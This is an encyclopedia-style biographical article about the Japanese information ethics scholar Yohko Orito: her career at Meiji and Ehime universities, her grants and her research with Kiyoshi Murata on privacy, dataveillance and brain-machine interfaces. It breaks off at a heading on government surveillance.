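# Yohko Orito, information ethics scholar at Ehime University

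## Education, doctorate and posts at Ehime University

Yohko Orito (折戸洋子) is a Japanese scholar of information ethics and, since October 2024, a professor at Ehime University in Matsuyama, on the island of Shikoku. She mainly studies privacy, particularly what companies and states do with personal information and how people in Japan regard it. Since about 2020 she has also studied brain-machine interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands for machines such as robotic arms, and what they might mean for people with disabilities. She has done most of this research with Kiyoshi Murata, a professor of commerce at Meiji University in Tokyo.

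Information ethics is the study of the moral questions that computers, data and networks raise, such as privacy, surveillance and the responsibilities of the professionals who build information systems. The field is often based in philosophy or computer science departments, but Orito came to it through management information systems (MIS), the business-school subject concerned with how organisations use information technology. Business students learn in MIS how companies collect personal data to help them sell things, so the question of what a company may do with a customer's data comes up early.

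Murata (2016), in *企業における情報倫理* ("Information ethics in companies"), made a broader case for the connection. He took from the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig the idea that the architecture of information systems, the way they are built, now constrains how people think and act. These systems have also brought problems that existing laws fit badly or do not cover. Murata treated these problems as a matter of corporate social responsibility, which makes them a proper subject for a commerce faculty.

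Much of the evidence for the dates in Orito's career comes from KAKEN, a public database that records the posts, projects and publications of researchers who hold KAKENHI grants. These are Japan's public research grants, awarded competitively by project.

### Graduate work at Meiji

Orito received her PhD in commerce from Meiji University in 2007, according to her speaker biography for the Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference (CPDP) in Brussels. Her Japanese staff page at Ehime University, *折戸 洋子*, lists the doctorate but no thesis title, supervisor or earlier degree, so her undergraduate university remains unclear. In these years she wrote papers with two older scholars, Murata and Hiroshi Yamashita. Yamashita worked on supply chains and organisational risk. Neither source identifies either man as her supervisor.

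Her early papers give a fair idea of how the doctoral work developed. The first, which she published in 2003 in the journal of Meiji's graduate school, dealt with the systems that firms use to manage personal information. A second, in 2004, compared Japan with the United States on the "strategic value" of protecting such information, which is a business-school way of putting the question: what does a company gain by it? (The English entries on the staff page date both papers a year later than the Japanese ones, with the same volume and page numbers.)

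By 2005 she was considering the influence of culture on privacy. That September she and Murata presented "Privacy Protection in Japan: Cultural Influence on the Universal Value" at ETHICOMP, an international conference series on the ethical and social effects of information technology. In a 2006 article of her own in the graduate school's journal, she asked whether information privacy is a "universal concept". Her work on Japanese attitudes to privacy over the next decade grew out of that question.

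Orito's papers with Yamashita draw on a different part of her training. In one on reverse logistics, the flow of used goods back up a supply chain, they suggested that a firm could pursue both higher throughput and environmental protection, although the two goals usually conflict. Others covered operational risk at different levels of a company's hierarchy and countermeasures against computer viruses. This work is not ethics in the philosopher's sense, but it explains why her later writing on privacy so often starts from how a business system works.

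In 2006 Orito held a fellowship grant of 600,000 yen from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science (JSPS) for a project on the ethics of management information "from the viewpoints of the individual, the firm and the environment". According to Ehime University's summary, she wanted to build a new interdisciplinary field, business information ethics, by treating business ethics and the problems of information technology together. She planned to give the field a theoretical basis, combine methods from the social and natural sciences, and study how social and cultural differences affect what organisations do about ethics.

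The summary of that project is also the best available description of the thesis. Orito reviewed and systematically organized the existing research on how companies protect personal information and privacy, examined the definitions, and included the results in her dissertation. Starting from current Japanese practice, she also proposed a suitable personal information protection policy, which she presented at international conferences.

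Orito and Murata raised the same concerns in *日本企業における消費者個人情報の利用と保護* ("The use and protection of consumers' personal information in Japanese companies"), an article published in 2007, the year of Orito's doctorate. They argued that ordinary Japanese people tend to equate protecting privacy with complying with the country's data protection law, which had come fully into force in April 2005. They thought this would distort how Japanese firms handled personal data and put them at a disadvantage in global business.

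### Posts

In 2007 Orito became a research associate of Meiji's Centre for Business Information Ethics, which Murata directs. Her first known post at Ehime dates from 2009, and no other appointment is recorded in between. In 2008 she wrote on how companies can keep the personal data they hold accurate and up to date, recommending "transparent" systems for managing data quality. She also gave a conference paper that year on how the role of corporate information systems departments had changed since the 1950s.

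KAKEN's *ORITO Yoko* lists her as a lecturer in Ehime University's Faculty of Law and Letters in 2009 and 2010 and as an associate professor there from 2011. During 2010 she was also a visiting scholar at the Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility at De Montfort University in Leicester, according to CPDP. In April 2016 she moved, still as associate professor, to Ehime's Department of Industrial Management in the Faculty of Collaborative Regional Innovation. She became a professor in October 2024. Ehime University's career history begins with the 2016 move, so this account of the previous seven years relies mainly on KAKEN's grant records.

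For 2014, KAKEN lists Orito as both associate professor and lecturer. The lecturer entry is almost certainly a mistake, because she was already an associate professor in June 2012, when she signed the final report on her first grant, and KAKEN gives her the same rank in its record of *Cross-cultural analysis on alienation caused by ICT-based services and organisational social responsibility*, a project that began in April 2013. The database compiles its list of posts from individual project records, so one outdated record would be enough to produce the extra entry. An outdated record probably also explains why KAKEN still lists her as associate professor in 2025, alongside the correct title.

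Her teaching has remained mostly in general management. She co-edited two introductory management textbooks, in 2016 and 2020, and wrote the second book's chapter on how convenience stores work. She also runs a *zemi*, a small seminar group in which Japanese undergraduates carry out a project under one professor, and much of her survey work at Ehime comes from it.

### Grants as principal investigator

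Orito has led five KAKENHI projects since her fellowship. The table gives them by Japanese fiscal year, which runs from April to March.

| Fiscal years | Subject | Scheme | Review field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2011 | Dataveillance and online privacy protection in business organisations | Young Scientists (B) | Business administration |
| 2012–2015 | Young people's online activity and the development of digital identity | Young Scientists (B) | Business administration |
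| 2017–2019 | The influence of social media on young people's identity development | Scientific Research (C) | Management |
| 2022–2025 | The ethics of brain-machine interfaces | Scientific Research (C) | Social welfare |
| 2025–2027 | Ethical issues in the use of brain-machine interfaces by people with physical disabilities | Scientific Research (C) | Social welfare |

These grants are modest compared with the (B) grants she has worked on under other leaders, which were worth about 16 or 17 million yen. The first project received 4.03 million yen over three years, including overheads, and the newest has 4.55 million.

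The first grant concerned dataveillance, the monitoring of people by continually collecting and processing data about them. In her final report, *ビジネス組織におけるデータベイランスとオンラインプライバシー保護に関する研究*, Orito (2012) wrote that she chose the subject because scholars had long discussed dataveillance by government agencies but had analyzed companies much less, even though companies, typically the big search engines, were becoming just as powerful. She combined a literature review with interviews and with questionnaires in Japan, South Korea and Turkey.

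Orito also wrote in the report that companies' use of personal data was growing more complex, and that it would be useful to study it in terms of digital identity, the image of a person that forms online, as well as privacy. The 2012 and 2017 grants funded such studies of young social media users. The focus of the first three projects thus moved fairly continuously from the companies that collect data to the people the data are supposed to describe.

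The turn to brain-machine interfaces is a sharper break, reflected in the change of review field from business to social welfare. It began before the 2022 grant, with a project Orito led from March 2020 to March 2021 on how far human beings can become cyborgs, funded by the Hitachi Foundation's Kurata grants. The two KAKENHI projects that followed are narrower and more practical, with disabled people as the intended users. The first seems to have been extended by a year, since a 2025 copy of Orito's KAKEN database entry, *折戸 洋子*, gives its end date as fiscal 2024, while the 2026 copy gives fiscal 2025.

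### Prizes and society offices

Orito's one individual prize is the Wakuta Hiroaki award, which the information management society 日本情報経営学会 gives to encourage promising papers. She won it for a Japanese article on dataveillance, arguing that companies' data systems quietly restrict what people can read and pass on. The article appeared in March 2010, but Ehime University dates the award to 2009, probably because March 2010 fell in the 2009 fiscal year.

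She shares two other prizes. In 2014 a society for social informatics honoured *IT Enabled Services*, a book that includes her chapter on social networks that encourage users to give their real names. In 2020 a paper she wrote with five colleagues won the best paper award at the Multidisciplinary International Social Networks Conference (MISNC) in Taiwan. It reported trials of their Online Attention Game, in which players post headlines and rate one another's so that they feel the pull of competing for attention online.

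She has held office almost continuously since 2017 in the society that gives the Wakuta award, first on its general affairs committee, then for four years on its prize committee, and since June 2024 on its international committee. She was also a delegate in the Japan Society for Management Information from 2021 to 2023 and has been one again since April 2024. Both are business-school societies, which makes Orito, who works on ethics, a management scholar by affiliation as well as training.

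### Regional studies

Besides her ethics research, Orito has run a series of studies on work and consumption, many of which compare Ehime with Tokyo or other large cities. *DX時代における飲食店のクチコミの活用* ("Using restaurant reviews in the age of digital transformation"; Orito, 2025) describes a project typical of how she runs these studies. The team asked 720 people in a questionnaire where they read restaurant reviews, what they look for and what they make of negative ones, and nine of them gave follow-up interviews. The researchers also interviewed two people with experience of running review sites, and in November 2024 they held a seminar in a Tokyo restaurant with four people from the trade, including a restaurant owner and the developer of a mobile ordering app. Students from Murata's seminar at Meiji helped to design the questionnaire. Since 91% of the respondents were students, and more than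 a third lived in Ehime, the survey is better evidence about young people's habits than about diners in general.

Her work on women's careers began with interviews of 16 career women in Ehime and Tokyo, which she and Masae Sonoda conducted between August and December 2017. They asked about the people and workplaces that had shaped the women's working lives. A later KAKENHI project, led by her Ehime colleague Nobuyuki Soga, started from the observation that Japanese research on supporting women's careers mostly assumes big-city conditions. The team surveyed women in financial organisations in Ehime and Tokyo and used conjoint analysis, which infers how much people value each feature of a job from their choices between jobs that combine those features differently. The features were pay, overtime, how rewarding the work is, colleagues, and the jealousy a promotion might provoke. The team found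 that preferences differed between the regional and urban women.

Orito worked with Takashi Majima, Yu Inutsuka and the Swedish researcher Per Fors on the sharing economy, in which people rent or lend homes, goods and skills through online platforms. They reviewed how academics in Japan and Sweden use the term. According to the abstract on the English version of Orito's Ehime University staff page, the definitions were similar, but Japanese researchers focused first on economic revitalisation and Swedish researchers on environmental effects. A companion study found the same split among politicians and policymakers, with more agreement in Japan and more party competition over the idea in Sweden. Orito has also surveyed students in Ehime and in large cities about the sharing economy, and has written a case study with Majima of a Japanese business that shares musical instruments.

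At least one of the local studies also concerns privacy. In 2018 Orito, Murata and two Ehime colleagues presented a case from Bizen, a city with an ageing population, where neighbourhood associations keep a list of residents to check on in a disaster. Such a list is useful only if it contains personal details that neighbours can see.

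## Work with Kiyoshi Murata, the Meiji centre and ETHICOMP

Orito works in Matsuyama, but most of her research on ethics has come out of the Centre for Business Information Ethics (CBIE) in Tokyo. According to CBIE's *About the centre*, Meiji University founded it in April 2006 to study information ethics in business organisations. The centre claims to be the only research institute in Japan that does so, which is plausible for so narrow a subject. In 2013, Murata put the number of active researchers in information ethics of any kind, worldwide, at "more than 200".

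The CBIE is mainly a network of researchers at different institutions. It has a director, a deputy director, two research fellows who also hold posts at Uppsala University in Sweden, and 20 research associates. Orito is one of the 13 associates who work at other institutions.

Four people matter most for her work. Murata, the director, has also worked on e-business and the quality of company information. Andrew A. Adams, his deputy, has a doctorate in computer science and a master's degree in law, and studies the social effects of computing and the laws that govern it. He was a founding member of the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation. Ryoko Asai, one of the research fellows, has a doctorate in politics and specialises in gender and computing. Yasunori Fukuta of Meiji University is not on the centre's staff list, but he is one of Orito's most frequent co-authors. He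 mainly studies which personal data consumers regard as sensitive and how they decide what to disclose.

### Murata's case for starting from business

Murata has studied information ethics since 1998. In his final report on a KAKENHI project that ran from 2010 to 2012, he wrote that he had thought from the start that the field's usual grounding in computer science and philosophy was incomplete. He argued that companies lead the development and use of information and communication technology (ICT), so research that ignores them loses touch with practice. He added that business scholars had enthusiastically taken up corporate social responsibility but had hardly looked at ICT.

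Murata (2010), in *Information Ethics in Business Organisations*, made the same point in terms of power. ICT can work as "an amplifier of power imbalance", so companies that build or run it must answer for its effects, including unintended ones. He also wanted companies to overcome their "nosism", or selfishness on behalf of a group.

Murata's 2016 article explains that unusual word with an argument from the philosopher Tomonobu Imamichi. A person normally starts with a goal and chooses among several means of reaching it. An organisation that already owns a powerful, general-purpose technology instead starts with the means and chooses among many possible goals. A retailer with a large customer database, for example, could use it to recommend products, adjust prices or sell the data. The moral question is then which goal to choose, and because a "we" makes that choice, the group must guard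 against its collective selfishness.

The computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn argued in 1991 that computer ethics should concentrate on actions that individual computing professionals can control. Murata pointed out that most engineers are employees whose influence comes more from their company than from their profession, so their employers are responsible too. But he still held engineers responsible. In *The development and use of ICT for human flourishing and prosperity*, Murata (2013) recalled an engineer telling him at a lecture that the market determines whether a system is good or bad. In Murata's view, nobody can assess a system's social risks better than the engineers who develop it.

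It is hard to explain why a company in a competitive market would go along with any of this. Murata rejected one common answer, that ethics is profitable in the long run, because it implies that a company should behave unethically whenever that is more profitable. He also conceded that competition gives companies good reason to keep a new system secret in its early stages, when outside criticism would help most. His argument therefore explains who is responsible better than it explains how to make them act.

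Another reason for Murata's programme was that researchers in Europe and North America dominated information ethics, and he thought their remedies did not always suit Japan. This reason did more to shape Orito's work. The group has repeatedly compared Japan with other countries to find out where it differs.

### How the collaboration works

A typical study begins with a shared grant. Members of the group take turns leading, and the others join as co-investigators. Orito belonged to Adams's project on social media and personal information (2012–2014), Murata's on the alienation that online services can cause (2013–2015) and Adams's on user-centred privacy protection (2015–2017). All three were large (B) grants. She also belongs to Adams's current project on digital legacies, the data and accounts that people leave behind when they die, which runs until March 2028. Murata and Fukuta are co-investigators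 on her brain-machine interface projects. Outside KAKENHI, the Centre for Business Information Ethics won a grant from the KDDI Foundation in 2011 to compare young people's online behaviour in Japan and Britain, with partners at the University of Reading.

Much of the research consists of questionnaires and interviews, and the group often runs the same survey in several countries. Murata's 2020–2022 project on cyborg technology (electronic devices worn on or implanted in the body) collected 1,563 responses from seven countries, including Chile, Denmark and China. For an earlier survey on state surveillance in eight countries, the team wrote the questionnaire in English and translated it into German, Japanese and Chinese. They surveyed only university students because they could not afford a wider sample. Much of the group's work shares this limitation, so it can compare students across countries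 but not whole populations.

Murata's 2010–2012 project had a small grant of 2.86 million yen, and Orito and Asai took part. His final report lists seven journal articles and 19 talks, and Orito was an author of 13 of these 26 items. KAKEN's *Studies on business information ethics* lists 67 "research products" for the same project, but it counts some items twice, including a talk on security cameras that Murata, Orito and Adams gave in Tübingen in 2012.

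The results usually go to a conference first, most often ETHICOMP, and some later become journal articles or book chapters. For example, Murata and Orito presented "Rethinking the Concept of Information Privacy: A Japanese Perspective", an eight-page paper, at ETHICOMP in March 2007. A 13-page version appeared in the *Journal of Information, Communication and Ethics in Society* in September 2008, with "the right to" added to the title. Routledge reprinted the article in 2020 in the collection *The Ethics of Information Technologies*. Ehime University lists all three, so counting Orito's publications overstates the number of separate studies.

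Her prize-winning work on dataveillance was published in a similar order, starting with a different conference. The earliest version in Meiji University's list of the centre's papers is in the 2009 proceedings of CEPE, another computer ethics conference. The Japanese article followed in 2010 and an English one in 2011.

### Who leads which strand

The order of authors is a fair guide to who led a study, because it is not alphabetical and changes from paper to paper.

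Orito wrote the dataveillance articles alone. She is first author of the comparison of online privacy in Japan and South Korea, a paper on the risks of Japan's national identification number, and the main papers on brain-machine interfaces since 2020. Murata is usually first author when the aim is to define or rethink a right, as in the papers on information privacy, the right to be forgotten and privacy after death. He also led the Japanese part of the surveillance survey and much of the work on cyborg technology. Adams led the international comparison from that survey and the articles on the history of Japanese data protection, where his legal training is useful. Fukuta leads the studies of consumers. Since 2023 Vanessa Bracamonte of KDDI Research, a telecoms company's laboratory, has led work on software that warns social media users about private details in their posts.

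Orito is first author of only four of the 18 publications that dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists for her. This understates her role as a lead author, because dblp leaves out her articles in Japanese and the brain-machine interface papers.

### ETHICOMP

Terry Bynum and Simon Rogerson launched ETHICOMP in 1995 at De Montfort University's Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility in Leicester. According to *ETHICOMP 2027*, Maastricht University's announcement of the next conference, the meetings take place about every 18 months. The Meiji group has close ties to the Leicester centre. Murata is an international research associate there, Orito was a visiting scholar there in 2010, and Rogerson wrote a paper with them in 2021 on how older Japanese people got information during the pandemic.

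The table shows Orito's record at the main conference.

| Year | Subjects of her papers and talks | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Culture and privacy protection in Japan | Author |
| 2007 | The concept of information privacy; a planned Japan–UK study of online privacy | Author |
| 2008 | Young people's awareness of online privacy policies; professionalism in the ICT industry | Author |
| 2010 | Security technology and risk in Japan | Author |
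| 2011 | Online privacy in Japan and South Korea | Author |
| 2013 | Japan's national identification number | Author |
| 2014 | Privacy after death | Author |
| 2018 | Cyborg athletes | Author |
| 2020 | Brain-machine interfaces; AI in medical information systems; sensitive data; responsibility in an AI-driven society | Author, open track chair |
| 2021 | Brain-machine interfaces; the privacy paradox; older people and digital technology | Author, session chair |
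| 2022 | Brain-machine interfaces; AI in sport | Author |
| 2024 | Brain-machine interfaces; consumers' privacy decisions | Author, session chair |
| 2025 | Brain-machine interfaces; what protecting one's privacy signals to others; ethics education for business people | Author, programme committee member |

That makes 24 papers and talks at 13 of the 22 conferences held so far. Orito was first author of nine, and Murata co-wrote all but one. She also wrote a paper with him for a Latin American offshoot of ETHICOMP in Argentina in 2011. The most recent conference was in Lisbon in September 2025. There was no meeting in 2026, and the next is in Maastricht in June 2027, where Murata and Asai will be on a keynote panel about global philosophy of technology.

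For the Lisbon conference, authors submitted an extended abstract of 1,000 to 1,500 words for anonymous review. Those whose abstracts were accepted could write a full paper for a Springer volume, and the organisers planned to invite the best-rated authors to expand theirs for a journal. The Springer volume includes Orito's brain-machine interface paper and a paper by Fukuta that she co-wrote.

The group also helps to run the conference. Universidade Autónoma de Lisboa's *ETHICOMP 2025* lists Murata and Adams on the steering committee, Orito and Fukuta on the scientific committee, and Murata as a programme coordinator. Murata co-edited the proceedings in 2021 and 2024. He is also on the editorial board of the journal that published the 2008 privacy article and at least four others by Orito. Such overlap is normal in a small field, and the abstracts are reviewed anonymously. Still, her ETHICOMP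 record is better evidence of her standing within this community than of her reputation outside it.

### The textbook and the student booklets

In May 2021 Murata and Orito published *情報倫理入門* ("Introduction to information ethics"), a 288-page textbook they edited together. Murata had long complained about how Japanese schools and universities teach the subject. In his 2016 article he wrote that they mostly teach manners and the law, so students learn a list of things not to do and stop thinking once they have checked the rules. The textbook instead begins with a chapter of cases, which introduces the case method widely used in business schools and links each case to a later chapter.

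The rest of the first part covers the history, aims and character of information ethics. The second part covers the main problems: privacy, surveillance, the professional duties of ICT workers, ownership and sharing, gender, and newer technologies such as AI and blockchain. Several researchers give their views on the field's future in the last chapter.

Orito contributed to the opening and closing chapters and wrote most of the chapter on surveillance, including the sections on dataveillance and digital identity. She also wrote the sections on the sharing economy and the ethics of cyborg technology. She has researched all of these subjects. She did not contribute to the privacy chapter, which is a little surprising given how much she has published on privacy.

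Orito and Murata also teach together through their *zemi* groups. Since 2015 the two groups have produced a series of booklets, with the students doing the surveys and interviews themselves. The first was a guide to job hunting through social media. The second, in 2016, explained the messaging app LINE to parents and teachers. For a 2019 booklet on sharing, the students ran their questionnaire in Japanese, English, Chinese and Spanish. *BCのABC* (2021) introduces blockchain to students outside the sciences. It opens with a manga, has sections meant to be read in three minutes each, and includes an interview with an association that promotes wild game meat and uses blockchain. Later booklets covered living with COVID-19 (2022) and virtual and augmented reality for disabled and older people (2025).

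In November 2023 Orito and seven of her students also presented a survey on virtual reality in social welfare, which they published as an article in March 2024.

### The Online Attention Game

The same interest in how young people behave online led to the Online Attention Game. Miha Takubo of Osaka International University, Orito and Murata presented a prototype in 2018, while all three worked on Orito's KAKENHI project about social media and identity. They wanted it to teach students without technical training how craving attention can distort their digital identity.

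*An Experimental Study on the Online Attention Game in a Remote Environment*, by Takubo, Obana and colleagues, describes how the game works. Players post headlines for one another to rate, either writing their own for online news or articles or using ones they find on the internet. The setting is like social media, except that a teacher can talk with the players afterwards about what they posted and why. The researchers can also use the game to study what people post when they want to be noticed.

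The team's main article on the game, from 2021, covers four classroom sessions, two with students and two with researchers, and a fifth held remotely with researchers. The team reported that students and researchers in the classroom sessions differed in what they posted and in how they rated others. The remote session went smoothly, and the team concluded that the game would be useful for teaching even during the pandemic.

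Five sessions are too few to support much more than that. Players react to one another, so one very competitive person can change how a whole group behaves. The students and researchers differed in age and occupation, and the sessions cannot separate the effects of the two. No students took part in the remote session, although they are the people the game is meant to teach. The team also cannot tell from these sessions whether anyone posts more carefully after playing. To find out, it would need to follow players over time and compare them with similar people who had never played.

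## Privacy and surveillance in Japan

In 1890, American lawyers defined privacy as "the right to be let alone". Orito asked what such a right means to people in Japan, and her answer changed between 2005 and 2009.

### Culture and the idea of privacy

In their 2005 ETHICOMP paper, Orito and Murata called the right to privacy "foreign to the Japanese culture". Japanese has no exact word for "privacy", and they wrote that many people use the borrowed word *puraibashi* without clearly understanding it. People tend to think it means that anyone may refuse interference whenever they like, which makes the right look arbitrary and self-serving.

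Their explanation was largely about manners. Japanese society treats cooperation as a mark of good character and assertiveness as a vice. People often leave important things unsaid and expect others to sense them. Someone who insists on being let alone therefore seems uncooperative and bad at communicating. Someone who demands control over their own data seems to distrust everyone who holds it.

Orito and Murata concluded that the data protection law Japan passed in 2003 owed little to public demand. They attributed the law to foreign pressure, mainly from OECD guidelines and a 1995 European Union directive. They worried that companies would obey the law and do nothing more. As an example, they cited a July 2001 report in the *Mainichi* newspaper that the printing company Toppan had sold a bankrupt mail-order firm's mailing list to another mail-order firm, with a security warranty attached.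 The manager in charge said that this was just a legal business activity.

The story illustrates the attitude well, but it is weak evidence that the attitude is distinctively Japanese, because it concerns only one manager, and a manager in London or Chicago might well offer the same defence.

Four years later, Orito and Murata took a very different position in *The Japanese Sense of Information Privacy* (Adams, Murata and Orito, 2009). With Adams, they called it an "academic myth" that the Japanese lack a sense of privacy. They traced the myth back at least to the anthropologist Ruth Benedict, who in 1946 cited the thin walls of Japanese houses. They argued that writers like Benedict had confused physical privacy with information privacy, which concerns who may learn facts about a person and pass them on.

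They argued that thin walls produced a rule about information. Under the "as-if" tradition, people who overhear something behave as if they had not. A couple could quarrel within earshot of the whole household, and nobody would treat the marriage as troubled unless the husband or wife asked for help.

They also drew on the Japanese distinction between *uchi* (inside) and *soto* (outside), and illustrated it with an imaginary sales meeting. Two colleagues from a technical department talk frankly about its problems until a man from finance joins them, when they become more formal and guarded. Then a salesperson from another company arrives, and the three colleagues act together as insiders. Each arrival changes who counts as an insider and, with it, what people will disclose.

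Adams and colleagues argued that Japanese people could safely tell quite private things to *tanin*, people with whom they had no continuing connection, because a stranger would have no later chance to use the information. Computer networks removed that safety, because an outsider such as a bank or an online shop keeps what it learns and stays in contact. They thought this was why the old norms stopped working and people began to want legal protection.

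Japanese courts had already begun to protect privacy. In 1964 the Tokyo District Court recognised a right to privacy in a case about a Yukio Mishima novel clearly based on the politician Hachiro Arita and his former wife. In 1981 the Supreme Court extended protection to criminal records, after Kyoto's city government gave a resident's record to an attorney.

The 2005 and 2009 papers are partly compatible. A person claims a right against others, whereas people observe the as-if tradition without being asked, so a society can have strong norms of discretion and still find it rude to invoke a right. Miyashita, writing on Japanese privacy law, takes roughly this middle position, stating that Japan has "no long tradition of privacy" but that community members' obligations to one another once marked the line between public and private.

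Orito's papers give conflicting accounts of where the law came from. In 2005 Orito and Murata denied that domestic demand was the main cause. Adams, Murata and Orito (2010), in *The Development of Japanese Data Protection*, emphasised pressures inside Japan, including the economic troubles of the 1990s and press criticism of Juki Net, a national network of residents' records. They also examined a technical reason for the delay. Japanese characters were hard to process in compatible systems until the 1990s, so what companies did with personal data attracted little notice. The 2010 account is more convincing because it explains the law's timing.

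The change of view also shows that arguments from culture are hard to test, because they can be used to explain opposite results. If Japanese people seem unconcerned about privacy, the explanation is that the concept is foreign, and if they seem worried, it is that the worry comes from old norms.

### What the data protection law leaves out

Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI) came fully into force in April 2005. It originally covered organisations and individuals that handled data on more than 5,000 people.

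*Rethinking the Concept of Information Privacy*, a 2007 conference paper by Orito and Murata, describes how people and organisations reacted to the act. After a train crash on the Fukuchiyama line in April 2005, hospitals citing the act refused to disclose the names and conditions of the victims, and relatives could not find out what had happened to them. Some people refused to be included on community or school lists, and others refused to fill in the census, which the act does not cover. Companies practised what Orito and Murata called "cold feet" compliance, avoiding anything questionable even when it was legal, because none wanted to be the first to face prosecution.

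The act made people nervous about data, but in Orito's view it did not protect privacy. In *Socio‐cultural analysis of personal information leakage in Japan* (2008), Orito and Murata blamed continuing data leaks partly on defects in the act and argued that Japan could not fix them by copying Western laws. In their view, a better law would take account of the distinction between insiders and outsiders, people's strong loyalty to their own group, and the gap between what they really think (*honne*) and what they say in public (*tatemae*).

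Orito's 2012 conference paper with Murata, "Atheoretical Legal Policy for Privacy Protection in Japan", examines how Japan's privacy law was made. According to the abstract that Ehime University publishes, lawmakers found privacy an elusive concept and deliberately limited the law to protecting personally identifiable information. They followed the OECD's eight principles and the European directive without working out why privacy matters. The resulting law regulates how organisations handle data more than it protects a right to privacy.

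A dispute the following year shows the kind of problem she had in mind. According to the nippon.com article *How Will Big Data Change Japan?*, the railway company JR East arranged with Hitachi to gather and anonymise passenger data from its Suica smart cards, intending to sell the results to other companies. Passengers objected when the arrangement became public in June 2013. A law based on identifiable information does little for people who object to the sale of their data even after their names have been removed.

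Other Japanese commentators have read the act similarly. Sakimura (2015), a specialist in digital identity, strongly agreed with a Professor Natsui that the act is "an administrative regulation", and suspected that the general public did not understand this at all. In their view, it often makes more sense to use tort law, under which people can sue for wrongs done to them. This is also the best reply to Orito. The courts had recognised privacy since 1964, so people had some protection even though the APPI left privacy out. But they had to sue, which is expensive and, if the 2005 paper is right about manners, embarrassing.

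Japan's parliament has since amended the act several times. Amendments passed in 2015 created an independent supervisory commission, removed the 5,000-person threshold and set rules for anonymised data. In a 2016 book chapter, Murata and Orito wrote that the revised law still did not conform to traditional Japanese norms of communication. Further amendments, in force since April 2022, made it easier for people to have a company delete their data or stop using it, and prohibited uses likely to encourage unlawful or unjust acts. In *Data Protection by Definition*, a 2022 legal report from the University of Passau, Hoffmann describes the act as establishing "fundamental privacy rights for data subjects".

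Orito's criticism is weaker than it was in 2012 because the act now gives individuals more powers of their own. But those powers still concern data that an organisation holds, and none of these amendments added a general right to privacy.

### Control over use

Her alternative, developed with Murata, starts from the usual definition of the right to information privacy as a person's right to control the circulation of information about themselves. That definition comes from the American scholar Alan Westin, who wrote in 1967, when organisations mostly kept data to themselves. Since then data have become easy to copy, pass on and match with other data, and nobody can keep track of where all their data have gone. Orito and Murata thought people would come to hold the right in contempt if nobody could exercise it.

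They also claimed that if many people asked to see and check their data, organisations could not carry on their ordinary work. This is doubtful, because European companies kept functioning after the 1995 European directive gave people a right of access.

Murata and Orito's 2007 proposal transfers part of the ownership of personal data to the organisations that hold them. In return, those organisations take on a fiduciary responsibility to act in the individual's interest, as a trustee would. Individuals keep five rights: to insist that organisations collect accurate and recent data, store them, protect them from improper disclosure and use them to promote the individual's welfare, and to have the use stopped. Organisations have matching duties and must also disclose how they manage data. In the journal version, *Rethinking the concept of the right to information privacy*, Murata and Orito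 (2008) summed up the change as a move to control over the use of information, rather than access to it.

The two definitions of privacy lead to different decisions for the hospitals in the 2005 train crash. If privacy means control over circulation, a cautious hospital withholds an unconscious patient's name because the patient has not agreed to its release. If privacy means control over use, the hospital asks what the name is for. It tells a mother where her son is because this serves him, but refuses to sell the same list of names to a firm looking for customers because that does not.

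This result is attractive, but the hospitals could have reached it without a new definition, because the APPI already allowed disclosure without consent to protect someone's life or body when consent was hard to obtain. The hospitals had misread the law in a way that Orito and Murata themselves considered overzealous.

The harder problem is who decides what promotes a person's welfare. The 2007 paper refers to "a socially authorised valuation standard" but does not explain who would set it. Toppan's manager could have said that people who like shopping by catalogue benefit from receiving another one. The 2008 version puts more weight on protecting people's autonomy and freedom. This is a better test, because a company can serve what it sees as someone's interests and still leave them less free. Orito examined this danger in her work on dataveillance.

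### The counter-control revolution

*The counter‐control revolution* (Orito, 2011) presents in English the argument that won her the Wakuta award. The title is a response to the American writer Andrew Shapiro, who had described a "control revolution" in which the internet let individuals decide what information they received and sent. Orito argued that companies were reversing this revolution.

1. To offer each customer a customised service, a company builds a system that continually collects personal data.
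2. The system sorts people into groups according to those data. Scholars of surveillance call this social sorting.
3. The sorting determines what information each person can reach or receives.
4. People do not see what the system has left out, so they do not know that anything has limited their choice.
5. Control over what people can learn and pass on has therefore moved from individuals to the companies that run the systems.

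Orito used the term "silent control" for the way a company can narrow what people see without banning anything. For example, an online bookshop might learn that a customer buys books on one side of a political question and fill the front page with more of the same. The customer then sees fewer of the other books and has no reason to notice. Her argument does not require the company to intend this, since a system built only to increase sales can have the same effect.

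She had presented a first version in 2009, two years before the American activist Eli Pariser popularised a similar worry as the "filter bubble". Her version concerns power more than narrow reading habits, so evidence that people still come across opposing views is a weaker objection to it.

The inference from step 4 to step 5 is the weakest. Every bookshop, newspaper and library chooses what to display, and customers can still search for a title or go elsewhere. Showing that control has passed to companies would require comparing what people find through such systems with what they would have found otherwise. Orito relied on business cases, which can show how silent control might work but not how much of it there is.

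The redefined right to privacy is also in tension with Orito's later work. In 2007 she and Murata wanted to give companies part ownership of personal data and trust them to use it for people's benefit, but by 2011 she was describing the harm companies can do while giving customers what they seem to want.

### Dividualisation, forgetting and the dead

In a 2014 paper on "dividualisation", Orito and Murata examined how this sorting affects people. The term builds on the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who wrote that modern systems treat individuals as "dividuals", or divisible beings. A lender sees a payment history, a shop sees purchases and an employer sees a social media profile, and each treats its own data as the person. Orito and Murata warned that this turns people into objects and weakens the habit of understanding somebody as a whole.

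They developed this idea in papers on social media and mental health. In 2015 they suggested that young people who constantly watch one another online might develop dissociative disorders, in which a person's sense of self breaks up. This hypothesis drew on research in psychopathology and their own observations of social media, and it needs clinical evidence before anyone should rely on it.

Orito and Murata also wrote early on about the right to be forgotten, now well known in Europe as a right to have personal data deleted. In a 2011 paper they proposed adding a "right to forget", which concerns what a system makes people remember about themselves rather than what others can find out about them. For example, a photo app might show someone a picture of a former partner every year on the same date. Orito and Murata argued that such "forced remembrance" harms the development of identity and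 intellectual ability, and that the law should limit how organisations use records of a person's past. The proposal follows from their emphasis on how data is used, since it objects to what the app does with a picture it already has.

In 2014, Orito and her colleagues asked whether privacy should continue after death. The dead have almost no legal right to privacy anywhere, but from a questionnaire and a literature review they concluded that people in Japan seem to expect such a right. They thought protecting it would matter for the happiness of the living as well as the dignity of the dead. Orito is pursuing the subject in Adams's digital legacy project, which NII, the institute that runs the KAKEN database, lists as an international comparison.

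### Government surveillance and the Snowden survey

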